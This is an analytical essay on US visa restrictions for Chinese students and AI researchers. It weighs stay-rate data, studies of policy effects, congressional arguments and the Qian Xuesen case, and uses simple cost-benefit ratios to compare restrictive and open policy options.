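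The latest declines extend well beyond China. Student-visa arrivals from all countries fell from 387,000 in August 2024 to 277,000 in August 2026, according to 科学网's *抵达美国的国际学生人数骤降令科学家担忧* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Nature article. The number of Indian graduate students fell by 34% in 2025–26, although no rule specifically targeted India.

Some of the drop in enrollment is unrelated to visas. Forty-two leading research universities admitted 11% fewer new doctoral students, and new federal research funding at MIT fell by more than 20%. The enrollment figures don't separate students who got no offer because a professor lost a grant from those who were refused a visa.

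The five-year stay rate for Chinese doctoral graduates has also fallen, from above 90% to 83%. NCSES, the US government's statistics center for science, estimates that 13,150 of the 15,800 who graduated in 2017–19 were still in the United States in 2023. The rate was 73% for all foreign graduates and 86% for Indians.

Part of the seven-point drop in the stay rate could come from a change of method. NCSES warns in *Stay rates for U.S. S&E doctoral degree recipients with temporary visas* that estimates from before 2011 may not be comparable with later ones because they come from different source data. The rate also varies with the economy. Dobberstein (2022), in *China, India face tech brain drain through US universities*, reports a CSET finding that fewer foreign graduates stayed after the dot-com crash and the 2008 recession.

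Proclamation 10043 could have had little effect on the stay rate of the 2017–19 graduates, who had their degrees before it existed. The first doctoral students it could have kept out would have started in autumn 2020 and mostly finished from 2025 onward, so a five-year stay rate for their classmates won't be available until about 2030.

### Studies that try to isolate the rules

Enrollment figures can't distinguish the effect of a visa rule from that of the pandemic, which closed consulates and borders in the same months of 2020. A better study compares people affected by a policy with similar people who weren't.

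*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of US-China political tension before the pandemic. Between 2016 and 2019, as relations worsened, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enroll in a US doctoral program, and those who did enroll became 4% less likely to stay afterward. A 4% fall from a stay rate of 90% would bring it to about 86%, a drop roughly half as large as the one in the official series. The estimates reflect political tension in general, including the early China Initiative and shorter visas for some graduate students from 2018, but the study ends before Proclamation 10043.

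The same researchers found that ethnically Chinese scientists in the US became 2% to 6% less productive. They found no drop in the average productivity of scientists in China, even though those scientists cited American work less. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the China Initiative with others who had worked with Europeans, and found that the first group's papers declined in quality. The two findings about China are compatible because only a minority of Chinese scientists had American coauthors, so a decline among them would barely change the national average.

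The cleanest evidence on work permission comes from a change to the H-1B visa. In October 2003 the annual cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000, but citizens of a few countries could use other work visas. Shih (2016) compared those countries with the rest and estimated that the lower cap reduced foreign enrollment at US colleges by 10%. So restricting jobs after the degree discourages people from coming to study, and the OPT fees would probably do the same. In the autumn 2026 Open Doors survey, 95% of colleges said that students would probably look to other countries if OPT disappeared (凤凰网). Colleges have an interest in saying so, but their answer is consistent with Shih's result.

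No study seems to have isolated the effect of Proclamation 10043, though it should be possible. A researcher could compare how many computer science graduates from Beihang and from a similar university that officials don't connect with the military began American doctorates before and after June 2020. The pandemic would have affected both groups about equally, so most of any new gap between them would be due to the rule.

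Without such a study, the effect can only be estimated roughly. If the rule keeps out 3,000 to 5,000 people a year, as CSET estimated, and each would have stayed enrolled for three years, there would be 9,000 to 15,000 fewer Chinese graduate students at any time, or between two fifths and two thirds of the decline of 23,000 since 2019–20. Using the 1,964 refusals in fiscal 2021 instead gives about 6,000, or a quarter of the decline. The rule may well matter for graduate enrollment, but it can't explain the much larger fall among undergraduates, who are exempt.

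### Push or pull

Growth in Chinese enrollment was slowing before most of the rules existed. According to Open Doors, it fell from 21% in 2012–13 to under 4% in 2017–18 and under 1% in 2019–20. The number of scientists returning to China was also growing long before 2018. SCCEI, the Stanford center that counted them, notes that China started its recruitment programs in 2006 and expanded them in 2008 and 2011. It also reports that the returning scientists were increasingly the stronger ones, mainly in chemistry. This fits merit-based recruitment better than it fits a general fear of prosecution.

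Estimates of the China Initiative's effect on departures depend heavily on how the earlier trend is treated. Kim cites the finding by Yu Xie and colleagues that departures of Chinese-descent scientists from the US rose by 75% after the program began. But Kim's table shows that they had already risen from about 900 in 2010 to about 1,400 in 2015. If they had kept growing at the same percentage rate, there would have been about 2,380 in 2021, or about 2,000 if they had grown by the same number each year. The actual figure was 2,621. This rough test suggests that something new after 2015 accounts for 240 to 620 of the departures in 2021, which is a real increase but much less than 75%.

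Where people went also helps separate push from pull, because hostility in the US should send people to many countries, while better jobs in China should send them only to China. Of those who left, 48% went to China in 2010 and 67% in 2021. Departures to other countries rose from about 470 to 865, a factor of 1.85. If departures to China had risen by the same factor, there would have been about 800 in 2021 instead of 1,756. The difference, about 950, is just over half of the total increase in departures. This is probably an upper limit for the effect of jobs and money in China, because a Chinese scientist who feels unsafe in America may go home even without a better offer.

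In the study by Flynn and colleagues, by contrast, students who stayed away from American doctoral programs became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries, which looks like push. Push may therefore matter more for students choosing where to train, and pull more for established scientists.

A third reason students return is family, which visa policy cannot change. In a 2024 survey of Chinese graduate students in US STEM programs, Kim reports, family reunification was the most common main reason for planning to return, given by 41% of those who planned to do so. Many are only children with aging parents. The surveyed students were roughly split between staying and returning, whereas 87% of earlier doctoral graduates had intended to stay. Kim presents this as a reversal, but the survey included master's students, who have always been more likely to leave. Among new doctoral graduates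 on temporary visas from all countries, the share intending to stay rose from 72.0% in 2018 to 75.8% in 2024, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*.

The pull is probably stronger for AI researchers than these figures suggest. The figures mostly cover chemists, physicists and biologists, and few of those fields have had a hiring boom like the one at Chinese AI companies. The data on departures also end in 2021, before that boom began. Even so, most of the senior AI researchers in the Carnegie follow-up were still in the US in 2025, so neither push nor pull had yet led many of the most knowledgeable researchers to leave.

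## Weighing a visa restriction: what is kept and what is lost

A government that restricts visas gives up some researchers in order to deny others to a rival. People who would stay and people who would take new skills home apply for the same visas, and officials usually can't tell them apart in advance. Whether a restriction does more good than harm depends on how many of each group it stops and how valuable their work is.

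### The sum for 100 students

An analyst in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects elite researchers, founders and executives to keep crossing borders because they have the networks and money. Students and mid-career engineers, the analyst expects, may move less. A student-visa rule therefore mostly affects people who have never trained a large model.

Most students kept out by a visa restriction would have learned research skills, since only the few graduates who later join a frontier lab learn its secret methods.

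At the latest five-year stay rate of 83%, the US would lose 83 long-term researchers by barring 100 doctoral students, and would prevent at most 17 returns to China, since some who leave go to other countries. If nothing else changes, the restriction is worthwhile only if each person who returns is worth at least 4.9 times as much to China as each person who stays is worth to the US (83 ÷ 17). This calculation treats any gain for China as an equal loss for the US, which overstates the harm from much peaceful research. In the Carnegie follow-up of 100 AI researchers, 87 stayed and 10 went to China, which raises the required ratio to 8.7.

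A lower stay rate would strengthen the case for restriction. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 25% of scientifically active graduates of US science and engineering doctoral programs leave the country within 15 years, and that the share is higher in AI. *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (Zhang, 2026) found that foreign citizens who earned US physics doctorates in 2025 left at nearly double the previous year's rate. If the departure rate of Chinese AI graduates also doubled, 66 of every 100 would stay and 34 would leave, and the required ratio would fall to 1.9. But the physics report says that changes in funding and visa policy "certainly" influenced the departures, so hostile policies can themselves lower the stay rate and make further restrictions look worthwhile.

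These ratios also assume that students refused a visa give up research, but most won't. CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* surveyed people with US doctorates in AI and found that the UK was the alternative they had most often considered, apart from their home countries. *Indian, Chinese students look beyond US as Trump tightens student visa rules* (General, 2026) reports that more Chinese and Indian students were looking at Europe and other parts of Asia by July 2026. Many others will train in China.

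Suppose 60 of the 100 end up working in China without American training. The table shows how many stayers a returnee must be worth before the rule does more good than harm.

| Would have stayed / returned | If barred students never work in China | If 60 do, each worth a tenth of a returnee | If 60 do, each worth half a returnee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 87 / 10 | 8.7 | 22 | Never pays |
| 83 / 17 | 4.9 | 7.5 | Never pays |
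| 66 / 34 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 17 |
| 50 / 50 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

The formula is *S* ÷ (*R* − 60*f*), where *S* is the number of stayers, *R* is the number of returnees, and *f* is the value of a home-trained researcher as a fraction of a returnee's. Once 60*f* exceeds *R*, the rule gives China more talent than it withholds, so it can't be worthwhile, however valuable returnees are. At an 83% stay rate, this happens when *f* exceeds 28%. If only 20 of the barred students worked in China, rather than 60, the threshold would be 85%.

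At current stay rates, the result depends mainly on how many barred students would work in China and how good they would be without American training. According to the Hoover Institution, more than half of DeepSeek's authors with known affiliations have never been affiliated with an institution outside China, so *f* is probably well above 28%. If most barred students also stayed in China, a broad ban would weaken the US and strengthen China.

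The best argument that returnees are unusually valuable comes from the Carnegie follow-up. Sheehan and Zhuang report that two of the ten who went to China founded companies, as did three of the 87 who stayed, so returnees were about six times as likely to be founders. With so few people, one different decision would change that ratio a lot, and a senior researcher at Google may matter as much as a founder. Still, an average returnee is plausibly worth several stayers. At an 83% stay rate, valuing one returnee as much as six stayers would justify the rule in the table's first column but not in the other two.

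### The case for restriction

The fullest case comes from *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The report identified about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged US Defense Department support and had Chinese collaborators. More than 700 of them involved institutions that the committee links to China's defense research and industry.

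One of the committee's examples is Ruopeng Liu, a doctoral student in a Duke University lab that built a device to hide objects from microwaves. Liu encouraged the lab to work with a Chinese group and, the committee says, allegedly transferred the lab's research to China. Duke lost patent and licensing opportunities. By 2018, Chinese state media were reporting mass production of related materials for stealth uses.

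The House Select Committee on the CCP doesn't accept that this research is harmless because universities publish it. Its companion report on student visas, *From Ph.D. to PLA*, argues that much of the research's value lies in raw data, shared laboratories, prototypes and early knowledge of results. Collins's laser study supports this.

The committee also argues that Chinese policies encourage scientists living abroad to help China through part-time work and joint research. A scientist who stays in the US therefore isn't purely a gain for the US. If each one who stayed gave China a tenth as much as a returnee does, the rule would deny China the equivalent of about 25 returnees instead of 17, and the required ratio would fall from 4.9 to 3.3.

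The committee also argues that Chinese students take funded places from Americans. At one university, federal grants or contracts paid for 402 of the 1,139 graduate staff positions held by Chinese nationals. If equally good students replaced half of the lost researchers and then stayed, the required ratio would fall from 4.9 to 2.4.

Both adjustments are reasonable, but the committee's evidence doesn't show how large they should be. Coauthors at Chinese institutions can usually collaborate without a US visa, so a student ban would not stop most of the joint papers. The committee's list of defense-linked institutions also includes 58 universities that a Chinese defense agency helps to run, among them Peking University and Tsinghua, so a large share of almost any set of joint papers would count as defense-linked. The two cases the committee emphasizes most are about hypersonic weapons and explosives,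 not training AI models.

### The case for openness

Simon cites the committee's defense report as part of a debate about what China gains from American universities. He thinks the better question is whether the US gains more. In his March 2026 brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, he points out that even students who go home spend years working in American laboratories first. The sum above leaves out that work. Simon also warns that broad restrictions push China to develop its own talent and make Chinese research harder for Americans to follow.

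Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's count for the Carnegie Endowment supports part of this argument. They partly blame US visa rules for the growing share of Chinese researchers who work in China. Sheehan and Zhuang want the US to attract and train more researchers through research grants, more certainty about visas and more investment in American high schools.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, also want the US to compete harder for foreign researchers. Supporters of restriction could use their data too. Of nine DeepSeek authors who had spent at least five years at US institutions, only three still had a US affiliation, which looks like the US training its competitors. Zegart and Johnston's advice makes sense if a better offer would have kept some of the others, but publication records can't show whether it would have.

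The committee responds to calls for openness by arguing that the exchange is unequal. China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers, for example, and expects researchers to serve state goals. This is a good reason to protect particular projects, but a weaker one for turning away students who would probably have stayed, because China's secrecy doesn't make their work in California any less valuable.

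### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen is the most famous example of what a returnee can do. He came to the US from China in 1935, earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and worked on rockets for the US military. In 1949 he applied for citizenship. The next year, officials accused him of having been a Communist, which he denied, and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave, they detained him and then restricted his movements for five years, partly so his knowledge would become outdated.

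The US let Qian go in 1955, during talks with China about detained Americans. He went on to lead China's missile program, which launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy, reportedly called the US treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did". The five-year delay evidently didn't make Qian useless to China, so his value probably lay more in skill and leadership than in secrets.

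One person like Qian could change the result. Suppose one returnee in 1,000 is worth 5,000 ordinary researchers and the others are worth one each. The average returnee is worth about six ordinary researchers, more than the 4.9 needed to justify the restriction when 83% stay. But exceptional people also stay. If one stayer in 1,000 is just as valuable to the US, the average stayer is also worth about six, and the restriction's losses outweigh its gains.

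The case is weak support for a visa restriction in other ways too. People remember Qian because the program succeeded, and forget returnees who achieved little. He also had Soviet help, as China's first ballistic missile, tested in 1960, copied a Soviet design. The committee itself says that many Chinese scientists trained in the Soviet Union became core contributors to the nuclear and satellite programs. China had very few rocket experts in 1955, so gaining one mattered far more than gaining another AI researcher would today.

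If the US had banned Chinese students in 1935, it would also have lost 15 years of Qian's work. His story is better evidence against driving out someone who wants to stay than for banning students.

### Narrower rules

The committee and Simon both want researchers to disclose foreign ties and want tighter controls on sensitive technology. They differ mainly over whether to judge applicants by their university or by the project they will work on. The table compares these and other options for 100 students, of whom 83 would stay and 17 return. The effects are assumed, and the assumption that no student who is turned away would work in China favors restriction.

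| Option | Cost or gain in stayers | Effect on returns | A returnee must be worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar all 100 | Lose 83 | 17 fewer | 4.9 stayers |
| Bar 20 from listed universities, who would return as often as the rest | Lose about 17 | About 3 fewer | 4.9 stayers |
| Bar 20 from listed universities, half of whom would return | Lose 10 | 10 fewer | 1.0 stayer |
| Admit everyone, but screen sensitive projects | Lose 3, who go elsewhere | Each returnee worth a fifth less to China | 0.9 stayers |
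| Keep 5 graduates out of frontier labs | 4 stayers each lose half their value | 1 returnee lacks lab experience | 2.0 lab researchers |
| Give faster permanent residence | Gain 5 | 5 fewer | Any amount |

Screening by university helps only if a person's university predicts whether they will return or do harm. The committee recommends denying visas to people affiliated with the 58 universities on its list. The list covers fewer than 2% of China's universities, but it includes Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Peking University, which ranks first in the world in Carnegie's count of AI researchers. If "affiliated" includes graduates, as it does in Proclamation 10043, the rule would come close to a general ban on Chinese AI researchers. It would have kept out Yang Zhilin, the Tsinghua graduate who founded Moonshot, but also Tsinghua graduates who stayed in the US.

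Simon prefers to screen projects. A student kept off one project can still come and work on another, so the US loses few of the students who would have stayed. But universities would need better records. The University of Maryland told the committee that its payroll data don't show which laboratory or research project a student works on.

Limiting access to frontier labs would be the most direct way to protect the know-how. In the table, five graduates would have joined a lab and one would later have taken its methods to China. Stopping that transfer would mean losing half the value of the other four, who are probably among the most productive people in the group. Some might also respond by joining a Chinese lab. Visa policy couldn't enforce the limit on people who already have permanent residence or citizenship. A lab can get part of the same benefit by dividing up its secrets instead.

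Faster permanent residence for people who already have US doctorates is the only option in the table that both adds researchers to the US and reduces returns, so the case for it doesn't depend on how much a returnee is worth. But the gain of five people is a guess, since many return for family or better jobs rather than because of the wait for a green card. Some who stay longer may also leave later with more valuable know-how.

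### Researchers beyond the reach of US visas

All these options affect only people who want to study or work in the US, and many of China's leading researchers never go abroad. In *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, Hsiao (2026) therefore interprets the Hoover study of DeepSeek as showing that visa curbs or export controls alone can't close the talent gap.

Conference data support this. By The Economist's figures, China would still have more than four-fifths of the China-educated researchers who work there even if a ban had kept everyone with a foreign graduate degree out of research.

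A new ban would also take years to have much effect. A student refused a visa in 2027 would have finished an American doctorate in about 2032 and then needed more time to learn how to train a frontier model.
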